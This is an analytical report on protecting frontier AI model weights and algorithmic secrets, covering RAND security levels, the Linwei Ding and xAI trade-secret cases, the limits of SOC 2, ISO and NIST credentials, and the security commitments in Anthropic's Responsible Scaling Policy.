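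At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer of an algorithmic secret, and the copy carries a hidden mark that identifies the person who requested it. At ISL5, the requester does not know who works on the secret. The request goes through an administrative office, a security officer checks the answer, and staff hand it over on a disk at an agreed place.

The recipe exists as code, as a document and in the memories of the people who developed it. The measures that protect each form differ:

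| Level | Code | Document | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Access only for people in certain roles | Summaries for other teams | Training, confidentiality agreements and exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Files with labels that block copying to unauthorised places | Watermarks, secure storage and clear desks | Background screening and monitoring of behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Individually marked copies | Travel rules and disclosure of relationships |
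| ISL5 | No network link to other compartments | Hand delivery by two people | Cleared staff who work in a single compartment |

Software can enforce most of the rules for protecting secrets in code and many of those for documents. For secrets that people remember, the company can choose and train staff carefully, monitor them and limit how much each person learns, but it cannot make a departing researcher forget. ISL3 is supposed to "likely thwart" insiders, and the study's definition of an insider includes an employee who passes on a secret they legitimately know. If that secret fits in two sentences and the researcher takes no files, the main obstacle at ISL3 is a confidentiality agreement. The claim that ISL3 would likely thwart insiders is much more convincing for a secret that runs to 20,000 lines of code.

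### Disagreements among the experts

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need for compartments and an insider-threat programme. They disagreed about physical security and about how much productivity a company should give up for security.

Some of those with conventional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielded rooms, soundproofing and similar measures were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it knows, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is right because states rarely disclose successful espionage.

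Several historical cases support the intelligence specialists. For example, in 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American officials did not find until 1952. A single overheard meeting could reveal a training recipe but not a weights file, so physical measures are better justified for secrets than for weights.

The sceptics still have a good point about cost, because attackers can choose the easiest route. If a state can recruit one of 200 researchers who know a secret, soundproofing the meeting room will probably not stop it. The case for expensive rooms is stronger once a company has reduced the number of people who know the secret and vetted those who remain. The question mostly doesn't arise for a company worried only about criminals and rivals, since the most expensive physical measures begin at ISL4.

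Experts on both sides of the argument generally accepted that strong security was needed and would reduce productivity, but they disagreed on whether the benefit justified the loss for a particular company. The problem is especially serious in AI research because good ideas often come from combining work in several areas, which strict compartmentalization discourages. In the recipe example, a researcher who gets only a summary may miss something she would have spotted in the full document.

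Suppose ISL4 slows research by a quarter, and a company would lose a year's lead over a rival if its secrets were stolen. The company would lose three months of progress every year to the slowdown, so on commercial grounds alone, ISL4 is worthwhile only if it reduces the annual chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points. Few companies could be confident of that. But this rough calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which could be far larger if the stolen technique made dangerous capabilities easier to develop.

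Only one of the 20 experts was an AI researcher, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little say in the study. More AI researchers might have estimated higher costs or suggested cheaper ways to get the same protection.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL3 or higher within a few years to start early on the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. Starting early keeps it possible to reach those levels in time without slowing research much, though a company could spend a lot on protection it never uses.

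### Techniques that may be better shared

The study takes no position on which techniques companies should keep secret. It acknowledges that publishing some of them could advance science and useful applications, and that whether to spread general improvements in AI is highly contested. The valuable techniques listed as examples in its appendix, including the transformer, come from published research, so even a company that publishes nothing today depends on what others published earlier.

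Whether a technique should be kept secret depends largely on what it does. One that improves medical reasoning could benefit patients everywhere, while one that helps non-experts develop weapons would be dangerous to release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest particular caution with techniques for improving a model after its initial training. These are often cheap, so a small group could apply them to a model whose weights are already public.

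Many cases are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models more useful and also better at doing what people want. Publishing it helped every developer make both improvements, including developers that others might have preferred to hold back.

Secrecy also achieves little if other researchers will find the same technique within weeks, and a company with fewer secrets can give more attention to protecting each one. The main argument for secrecy is that publication is irreversible, whereas a company that is unsure whether a technique is dangerous can wait and publish later. That is a good reason to delay publication while someone assesses the risk, but a weak one for keeping everything secret indefinitely.

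### The theft of Google's files

The best-documented recent case is that of former Google engineer Linwei Ding. He took chip designs, which fall outside the study's definition of algorithmic insights, but also software for coordinating thousands of chips to train large models, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026).

Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors eventually alleged that he had taken more than 1,000 files, and they presented evidence at trial about more than 2,000 pages. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

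Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes other warning signs. Prosecutors said that Ding had not told Google about his links to two Chinese companies, one of which he founded. While he was in China promoting that company, an intern used his identification card to make it look like he was at the office.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, a judge threw out the espionage counts but left the trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

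On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

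The United States also imposed sanctions on his company in October. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the sanctions also cover MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm that the State Department accuses of financing the company. MiraclePlus denies having invested.

The reports on the case do not fully describe Google's controls, but they did not stop a year of uploads. ISL3 calls for software that detects and blocks transfers of sensitive data to outside accounts, and for monitoring that might have flagged the uploads.

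The trick with the identification card worked because a card reader checks the card, not the person holding it. Biometric entry, which ISL4 requires for selected high-risk areas, would make this harder. ISL4's disclosure rule might have revealed Ding's outside roles, but only if he had answered honestly or someone had checked.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ding's case as an example of the risk from former employees, but he uploaded the files while he still worked at Google. An exit interview would have come months too late, and it would have relied on him to admit what was in his personal account.

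### xAI's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI claimed that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they moved to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged any theft or that the employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

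xAI revised its complaint to focus on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, Lin dismissed this version permanently on 15 June. She found that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed its secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI induced him to misappropriate them. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* adds that asking candidates about their previous work does not, in the court's view, amount to inducing them to reveal secrets. xAI has also sued Li personally, and he denies wrongdoing.

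The dismissal does not establish that xAI's controls failed, because the court never held a trial on whether the employees took anything. If they did copy source code, the relevant safeguards would be the same transfer limits as in Ding's case. Leaks in job interviews are harder to prevent, because the former employer is not present and an engineer can describe a technique without copying a file. Compartmentalizing information would limit how much any one engineer could reveal, and recruiters can tell candidates not to discuss confidential work.

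Neither case suggests that a company can rely on the courts to protect its secrets. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence, and many training techniques would have lost their value by then. Prosecutors also had upload records and thousands of pages to show the jury. If a researcher memorises a short recipe and repeats it to a new employer, there may be no such records, and the original company may never find out.

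## What it means to align with a security standard

RAND's security levels have no auditor or certificate, so a developer that wants to show outsiders evidence of its security relies mostly on the general standards that banks, hospitals and software companies also use. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which first applied to its models in May 2025, requires the company to "align to and, as needed, extend industry-standard security frameworks". "Align" has no agreed meaning, so a company could use the word after adopting parts of a standard or after an outside auditor had spent months checking its systems.

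### Four claims that sound alike

The weakest claim a company can make is that it draws on a framework. Anthropic, for example, writes that its security programme incorporates standards from NIST SP 800-53 and from the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's practices for writing software securely. SP 800-53 contains about a thousand controls and refinements of controls, and a company could truthfully say that it draws on SP 800-53 whether it had adopted 50 of them or 500.

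A company can also map its controls to a framework by making a table that matches each safeguard with the requirement it addresses. Mapping is a good way to find gaps, but it does not show that anyone follows the safeguards. It also depends on judgement. According to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, the US accountants' institute AICPA publishes a mapping between its 61 criteria and SP 800-53 that lists 385 related pairs. Open Security Architecture's separate mapping, made from ratings by AI models, includes only 135 of those pairs. Two companies with identical safeguards could therefore report very different coverage of SP 800-53.

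The third claim is that a company holds an attestation, which means that an independent accountant has examined the company's written statement about its controls and given an opinion on it. The best-known example is a SOC 2 report. The accountant does not issue a certificate, though companies often call SOC 2 a certification, as Anthropic did in 2025.

Certification means that an outside body has confirmed that a company meets a standard's published requirements. Another organisation usually supervises that body. For example, Anthropic got its certificate for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, from Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Authorisation is a customer's decision, usually a government's, to use a system and accept the remaining risk.

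Attestation and certification provide much better evidence than the first two claims, but neither is always stronger than the other. A certificate may list little more than the name of the standard and the part of the company it covers, while some SOC 2 reports describe every test and its result.

### What each instrument examines

| Instrument | What it covers | Who examines it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
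| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of the controls over a system at a given date | Independent accounting firm | Report with an opinion |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of the controls over a period | Independent accounting firm | Report with an opinion, the tests and their results |
| ISO 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Certification body | Certificate |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Certification body | Certificate |
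| CSA STAR Level 2 | Security of a cloud service | Accounting firm or certification body | Entry in a public registry |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Catalogue of controls for any organisation | Whoever the organisation or its customer appoints | No certificate from NIST |
| SSDF | Software development practices | Often the developer itself | No certificate from NIST |
| SLSA | How and where a piece of software was built | Anyone who checks the build record | Signed record of the build |
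| FedRAMP | Cloud service for US federal agencies | Independent assessor, then government officials | Authorisation |

SOC 2 deserves the most attention because developers cite it so often. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the criteria for the five categories in its title. A company can have an auditor report on just one category, such as security. Management writes a description of the system and states that its controls meet the criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on both.

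A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether a company's controls are designed effectively, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operate effectively. A company that mentions only "SOC 2" could mean either.

ISO 27001 applies to an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its security. The organisation sets the system's boundaries, assesses its own risks and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it has left out. Certification usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It shows that the organisation manages security systematically, but not how capable an attacker the organisation could stop.

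ISO 42001 takes a similar approach to the development and use of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard's purpose as the responsible, ethical and effective use of AI. Preventing weight theft is at most a small part of that purpose, so a company could earn the certificate with ordinary protection for its weights.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit that publishes a catalogue of controls for cloud services and keeps a registry called STAR. At STAR Level 1, a company assesses itself. At Level 2, an outside auditor checks the CSA's controls in addition to a SOC 2 examination or an ISO 27001 audit. Level 2 is therefore more specific to cloud services than either alone, but it depends on the same kind of scope statement.

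NIST does not certify companies against SP 800-53. It publishes three standard sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. A claim to follow SP 800-53 therefore means little unless the company also names the baseline, the assessor and the values it chose where the controls leave them open.

The SSDF and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) both deal with software. SLSA uses a signed record of how a program was built, so a company can reject any program whose record is missing or wrong. Anthropic uses SLSA to check signatures when it builds software. This should help against an attacker who slips malicious code into a program that runs on the same servers as the weights, but it does not help against an engineer who has permission to copy the weights.

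FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services its agencies buy. Traditionally, an independent assessor tests the service against a set of SP 800-53 controls, and an agency decides whether to authorise it. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) has its own process, which also applies to AI systems. Its officials can approve a system that departs from the standard controls if the owner documents the departures. The owner must then track and close any resulting risks. An authorised system may therefore have known weaknesses that an official has temporarily accepted.

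### A clean report on the wrong system

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot and trains its models on a separate research cluster. The developer has a SOC 2 Type 2 report for January to June. The system description in the report covers the chatbot, the servers that run it and the staff who look after them. The auditor tests 80 controls, finds no failures and gives a clean opinion. The research cluster, which the system description leaves out, holds the weights of every model the company has trained, and 300 researchers can read them.

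The developer can truthfully tell a regulator that it has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report, but the report contains no evidence about the cluster because the auditor had no reason to examine the cluster.

The report does show that, over those six months, the chatbot's controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep its promises to customers. This helps a hospital decide whether to send patient data to the chatbot. The report also provides some indirect evidence about the security of the weights, because the chatbot's servers hold a copy of the released model and some controls, such as background checks on new staff, may apply to the whole company. However, the auditor may not have tested these controls on any researchers, and a thief can take whichever copy of the weights is easiest to reach.

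AICPA's rules allow this outcome in several ways, most importantly by having the auditor examine the system that management has described. For example, the SOC 2 report published by ANS (2025), an IT services company, covers its "Managed Service Solution System" and only the security criteria. Such a scope is acceptable because SOC 2 reports are meant to inform customers about the service they are buying.

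Management also has a large say in what counts as success. Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination, those objectives relate to the company's commitments to customers and the requirements of the system. For example, one criterion says that a company restricts physical access to its facilities and protected information, and the auditor checks whether the restrictions are good enough to meet those commitments and requirements. If the developer has promised customers to keep their conversations private but has never promised to protect its weights from a criminal gang, the auditor has no such promise to test. System requirements can also come from laws or industry guidelines, so a legal duty to protect weights might give the auditor a requirement to test.

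The criteria are broad. Each comes with more detailed "points of focus", but the AICPA does not require the auditor to assess whether a company has addressed every point. This flexibility makes sense for criteria that have to suit payroll companies as well as AI developers, but it also allows two companies to satisfy the same criterion with controls of very different strength.

An audit report can also leave gaps where a developer relies on suppliers. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that management can leave a supplier's services out of the detailed examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. It contrasts this with an examination of a whole cybersecurity programme, where management remains responsible for all controls, including those that suppliers operate. If the developer in the example rents its servers from a cloud company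 and carves that company out, a reader needs a second report to learn who can enter the data centre.

Accounting standards allow developers to avoid these limits. The AICPA lets auditors apply the criteria to a particular type of information across one or more systems, so a developer could commission an examination of its controls over model weights wherever it keeps them. It could also add the confidentiality category, which covers trade secrets and other proprietary information, to get evidence about its algorithmic secrets.

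Another option is a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which normally covers the whole organisation and produces a report that anyone can use. Management still sets the objectives and can narrow the scope, so a reader would have to check both. But this examination would suit a developer that wanted to convince the public that its research cluster was secure much better than SOC 2 would.

An outsider would have trouble spotting the gap in the chatbot example, because use of a SOC 2 report is restricted to people who know enough about the system to understand it, such as customers, business partners and some regulators. Everyone else sees only a brief statement on a website. A regulator that can get the full report should start with the system description and the list of excluded suppliers, because successful tests are irrelevant if they were all run on a different system.

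The quality of the audit also matters, so anyone relying on a report should check who signed it. AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services, and it threatens action against its members if auditors failed to follow professional standards. It does not name the vendor or connect it to any AI developer, and the allegations may be false.

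### What Anthropic and OpenAI hold

Both companies publish lists of their credentials, mostly for products they sell to businesses. On a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API (which lets other companies' software use its models), Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, along with a configuration for handling US health data.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, shows which of eight enterprise products and programmes fall under SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a standard for managing privacy. OpenAI's trust portal has more detail on the ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025.

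The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) covers two of Anthropic's Claude services and describes both as running in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment".

| Developer | Credential | Scope as stated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Listed for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
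| Anthropic | Texas certification, Level 2, April 2026 to April 2029 | Claude for Enterprise and the API |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 report for January to June 2025 | ChatGPT business products and the API |

These lists look similar, and a customer would learn little from them about which of the two companies is more secure, and even less about the risk of stolen weights. A production environment presumably includes the servers that handle customer requests, which hold copies of some weights. But it doesn't have to include the clusters where the companies train new models or the storage where they keep unreleased ones. The underlying reports may cover more than the public summaries suggest, but outsiders have no basis for assuming so.

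The period that a report or certificate covers also matters. The SOC 2 report that OpenAI described covers six months that ended in June 2025, so it provides no evidence about how controls worked after that. The Texas certificate is valid until 2029, but Anthropic will probably have rebuilt much of the system by then.

The status of some credentials is hard to establish from public sources. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had achieved Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Level 2. The Alliance's registry listing for the company, dated October 2025, shows an ISO 42001 entry but no Level 2 entry, and Anthropic's page on its commercial products doesn't mention STAR. The missing registry entry doesn't prove the claim was wrong, since it could have lapsed or be listed elsewhere. A reader who wants to rely on this credential could ask Anthropic for the audit report.

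OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that the company's data protection practices "align with" CSA STAR, the SOC 2 criteria and several ISO certifications. OpenAI has a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, but readers couldn't tell that from this sentence, because "align with" would be just as accurate for a standard that no auditor had ever checked OpenAI against.

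Companies can also overstate what a genuine certificate shows. Anthropic has written that its certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks", citing ISO 42001 as an example. A certifier can confirm that Anthropic has a working process for assessing AI risks. But the standard does not list the attackers and attack routes that a threat model for model weights must include, so the certificate is weak evidence that Anthropic's threat model is complete.

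### Whether general standards are enough

Protecting model weights is mostly ordinary security work. RAND lists 19 controls related to model weights, and a bank's security team would recognise nearly all of them, including encrypting files, limiting access by role, separating networks, installing updates and posting guards. Only one control includes a technique specific to machine learning, namely differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model reveals about individual items in its training data.

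Anthropic added more than 100 controls for the ASL-3 Security Standard and described four in detail: approval by a second person, a list of programs allowed to run on staff devices, stricter review of code changes, and a limit on outgoing traffic. Of these four, it considered only the limit on outgoing traffic unusual and experimental.

General standards are also more practical because thousands of auditors already know how to use them. A new AI standard would require training new assessors, who might disagree about what it meant. A company that fails at basic security should fix that first.

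One argument against relying on general standards is that weights carry unusual risks. RAND's list recommends regular backups, which is standard advice because most organisations fear losing data. For a frontier developer, theft may be much worse than loss, and every backup is another copy to steal. An auditor using a general checklist might give a company credit for having five backups, when it would be better to ask why the company needs more than one.

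Encryption requirements have a similar weakness. General standards ask companies to encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a typical AI chip has to use decrypted weights. A company could pass every encryption test and still leave the weights readable in the memory of thousands of chips.

These credentials also aren't tied to a class of attacker. A company with an ISO 27001 certificate might stop only amateurs, or it might be able to resist an organised criminal gang. DoD takes the middle position that its normal process and controls apply to AI systems but need tailoring because AI has "unique security considerations".

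The two cases are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the catalogue of controls from the selection made from it. SC-7(10), the SP 800-53 control on preventing exfiltration, is among the most relevant to the theft of weights, but NIST does not include it in its low, moderate or high baseline. A company could therefore implement a whole baseline and never test whether someone could send the weights out of its network. RAND's SL3 framework and the draft for SL5 both build on SP 800-53, which suggests that general catalogues contain most of what developers need, but someone still has to choose the right controls for weights and specify the details those controls leave open.

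### NIST's overlays for AI

Since 2025, NIST has been developing overlays that, like the draft for SL5, select controls from SP 800-53 and adapt them to a particular purpose. With these overlays, an organisation can keep its existing controls and add what AI requires.

NIST began the project as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and published a concept paper in August 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The content of the earlier documents did not change. The project covers five uses of AI, one of which, security controls for AI developers, is directly relevant to companies that train frontier models.

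NIST's progress on the overlays has been slow. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) instead planned to publish an introductory volume and the overlay for predictive AI by the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October, the January outline was still the latest document on the project page. The outline lists the volume for developers third among the four overlays, and in it NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

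The outline is about using predictive AI, and its examples are screening job applicants and forecasting when machines need maintenance. It assumes that an organisation has already implemented NIST's moderate baseline, which is a reasonable starting point for a company screening applicants but would be a poor one for a frontier developer. NIST's moderate category is for failures with serious effects, and its high category is for failures with severe or catastrophic effects. Weights that could help someone build a biological weapon if stolen belong in the high category. NIST has asked for comments on the outline's assumption and intends to revisit it.

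The sample controls would also change little. The outline's summary table lists 11, including SC-7(10). NIST plans to add explanatory discussion to all 11, but to recommend a value for the blanks in only one, on scanning for vulnerabilities. It marks no changes to the text of the requirements. Under SC-7(10), a company would still decide how often to test whether someone could smuggle data out.

The table is only a sample, and NIST may be stricter in the volume for developers. For now, a frontier developer that claims to align with NIST's AI overlays can cite only a concept paper and an unfinished outline written for companies that use a different kind of AI.

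## What AI developers have committed to

A SOC 2 report is the same kind of document for a payroll software company as for a frontier AI developer. Developers make their AI-specific commitments in frontier safety policies, which they write themselves and can change. These policies base the safeguards a model needs on its capabilities. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs better protection than one that can only write essays.

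Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and calls it the first of its kind. The company keeps old versions online with a log of changes, so outsiders can track how each security commitment has changed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers have their own policies with different thresholds and terms, so readers cannot infer their commitments from Anthropic's.

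### How a capability triggers a security requirement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the ASL-3 Security Standard first applied to a model. It set four capability thresholds and matched each to a level of security.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
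| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop such weapons | ASL-4 (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

ASL-3 security is mainly meant to stop attackers without state backing, while ASL-4 security would have to stop states. The weapons thresholds require security as well as filters on the model's answers because someone who steals the model can run it without the filters.

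Version 2.2 required a full round of testing only when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling both would be enough. The other trigger was six months of accumulated improvements to finished models, such as better prompting.

Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 was the first model treated this way. Anthropic had not established that the model met the weapons threshold but could not rule this out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later.

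Anthropic decided internally whether its security was good enough. Staff compiled a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They then had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy. Outside experts could give feedback but had no veto.

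If a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic had it, the two executives could approve a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic said it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. A footnote made an exception. If a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, admit the overall risk and press the US government to act.

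Anthropic defined some of the triggers much more precisely than the protections. For AI R&D-5, it estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of 3, for a combined factor of about 35 a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, or 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Reaching it would trigger the ASL-4 Security Standard, for which Anthropic had published only the aim of stopping theft by states.

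### The four criteria of the ASL-3 Security Standard

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy's summary refers to "non-state attackers" instead, but the full text includes state-sponsored hackers whose attacks are untargeted. It excludes both state-sponsored hackers who specifically target Anthropic and about ten exceptionally well-resourced non-state groups.

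To show that it meets this aim, Anthropic must satisfy four criteria. The first is threat modelling. The company must map how likely threats, sensitive assets and attack vectors relate to one another, identify the resulting risks, and plan how to revise the threat model. The policy suggests using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

The second criterion, on security frameworks, requires Anthropic to align with industry standards, build strong barriers around the model weights, check the software and hardware that go into its systems, monitor for intruders and set traps for them. The policy lists RAND's 2024 report among the guidance to follow "where appropriate", so it does not commit Anthropic to a particular RAND security level. This criterion also contains the only number in the four, an expectation that roughly 5 to 10% of employees will work on security or closely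 related tasks.

The third criterion, on audits, contains the three expected checks: validation of the threat model, sampling and expert red-teaming. Anthropic must develop plans for the audits and share the findings with management, but it does not have to publish them.

The fourth criterion covers third-party environments, such as a cloud company's data centres. Anthropic must document how its models will meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's systems with different safeguards.

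### What Anthropic reported in May 2025

Anthropic described only a few of its more than 100 new ASL-3 controls in enough detail to assess. To access the model weights, an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account still needs someone else to approve the request. Anthropic did not specify who may give that approval, so outsiders cannot tell whether a manager could pick a compliant subordinate.

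Anthropic's staff computers run only programs on an approved list, a technique called binary allowlisting. The company claimed that this and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". The claim is sensibly modest, since a skilled intruder may be able to misuse a program already on the list.

The limits on outbound bandwidth were preliminary. Anthropic expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to extract the weights unnoticed, which implies that they were not that low in May 2025. Setting the limits had already helped the company by forcing it to learn how data leaves its systems. Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that ever became necessary.

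For the most sensitive code, Anthropic introduced extra reviews, cryptographic signatures on every change and a named team responsible for each critical part. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but an auditor would want to know whether any change can go through with only Claude's review.

Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles" and concluded that it had met the staffing expectation. Its share was 0.2 percentage points above the lower bound. "Security-adjacent" is broad enough that a company could change its figure by reclassifying a few jobs. The share would also fall to 2.6% if the company doubled in size without hiring anyone for security. Even a high share indicates only how much effort a company puts into security and doesn't show whether its defences work.

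For third-party environments, the report listed controls that partners must have, including multifactor authentication, code review by more than one person, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. It gave no results from checks on whether partners had them.

Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Every large company has some exceptions, and admitting them is better than claiming to have none. But the number of controls means little unless the exceptions are also known. As a hypothetical example, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights would give almost no protection if it exempted an automated account that many engineers can use.

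Anthropic wrote that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions for improving it. That is some evidence that the company sought outside criticism before declaring that it had met the standard. However, its account did not name the auditors or describe their suggestions, so readers cannot judge how serious the problems were or whether Anthropic fixed them. The audits it described also covered the design of the controls, not whether staff followed them.

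### Planned controls and actual controls

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of 17 groups of security measures that it planned for ASL-3. Many of these measures reappear in the 2025 report, including approval by a second person, the approved list of programs, and decoys to catch intruders. The 2024 list described some of them in more detail. For example, the decoys were to include fake model weights.

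The 2024 list did not include the limit on outbound bandwidth, which Anthropic later singled out as its most distinctive control. This is a good argument against fixing a list of controls years in advance, because a company held to the 2024 list would not have had to develop what may be one of its most useful defences against the theft of weights.

But without a fixed list, outsiders can't easily tell which plans Anthropic dropped. The 2024 plan included several levels of staff clearance and regular sweeps of offices for hidden surveillance devices. Anthropic's May 2025 description of its controls mentions neither. The company may well have both, since it described only some of its measures and had good reason to keep others secret.

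The policy has moved in the same direction. Version 2.0, also from October 2024, made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It specified the attackers in scope more exactly, but the defences less exactly. It also removed the lower ASL-2 standard's commitment to protect against distillation, on the grounds that the models stored under that standard were not yet dangerous enough to need it.

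In May 2025, the month ASL-3 first applied, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers. Shortly afterward, Anthropic declared that it had met the standard. Its reasons for the exclusion may be sound, but the timing makes the declaration weaker evidence that security had reached the level promised earlier.

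### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four times by July. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the parts of version 3.4 that relate most directly to theft.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
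|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | Research projects on extreme security, and central records of AI development that AI systems check for threats | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, and controls on even the most privileged insiders |

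Anthropic's plan is stricter than what it recommends to others in the first row, but weaker in the second. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace scarce weapons experts would probably require SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. But it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3's, and ASL-3 does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company.

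The third row shows the biggest change. Version 2.2 required security against states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Version 3.4 only recommends that level of security, and commits Anthropic to research and monitoring that might help achieve it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause, but stresses that it did not lower any existing mitigations. The rewrite therefore weakened promises about future models more than protections for current ones.

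Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses development to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

This argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to security. If three companies have equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, a thief will target that company, so extra protection at the other two does little to prevent the capability from being stolen. The argument is much weaker for a company ahead of its rivals, because a thief who wants the newest capability can get it only there.

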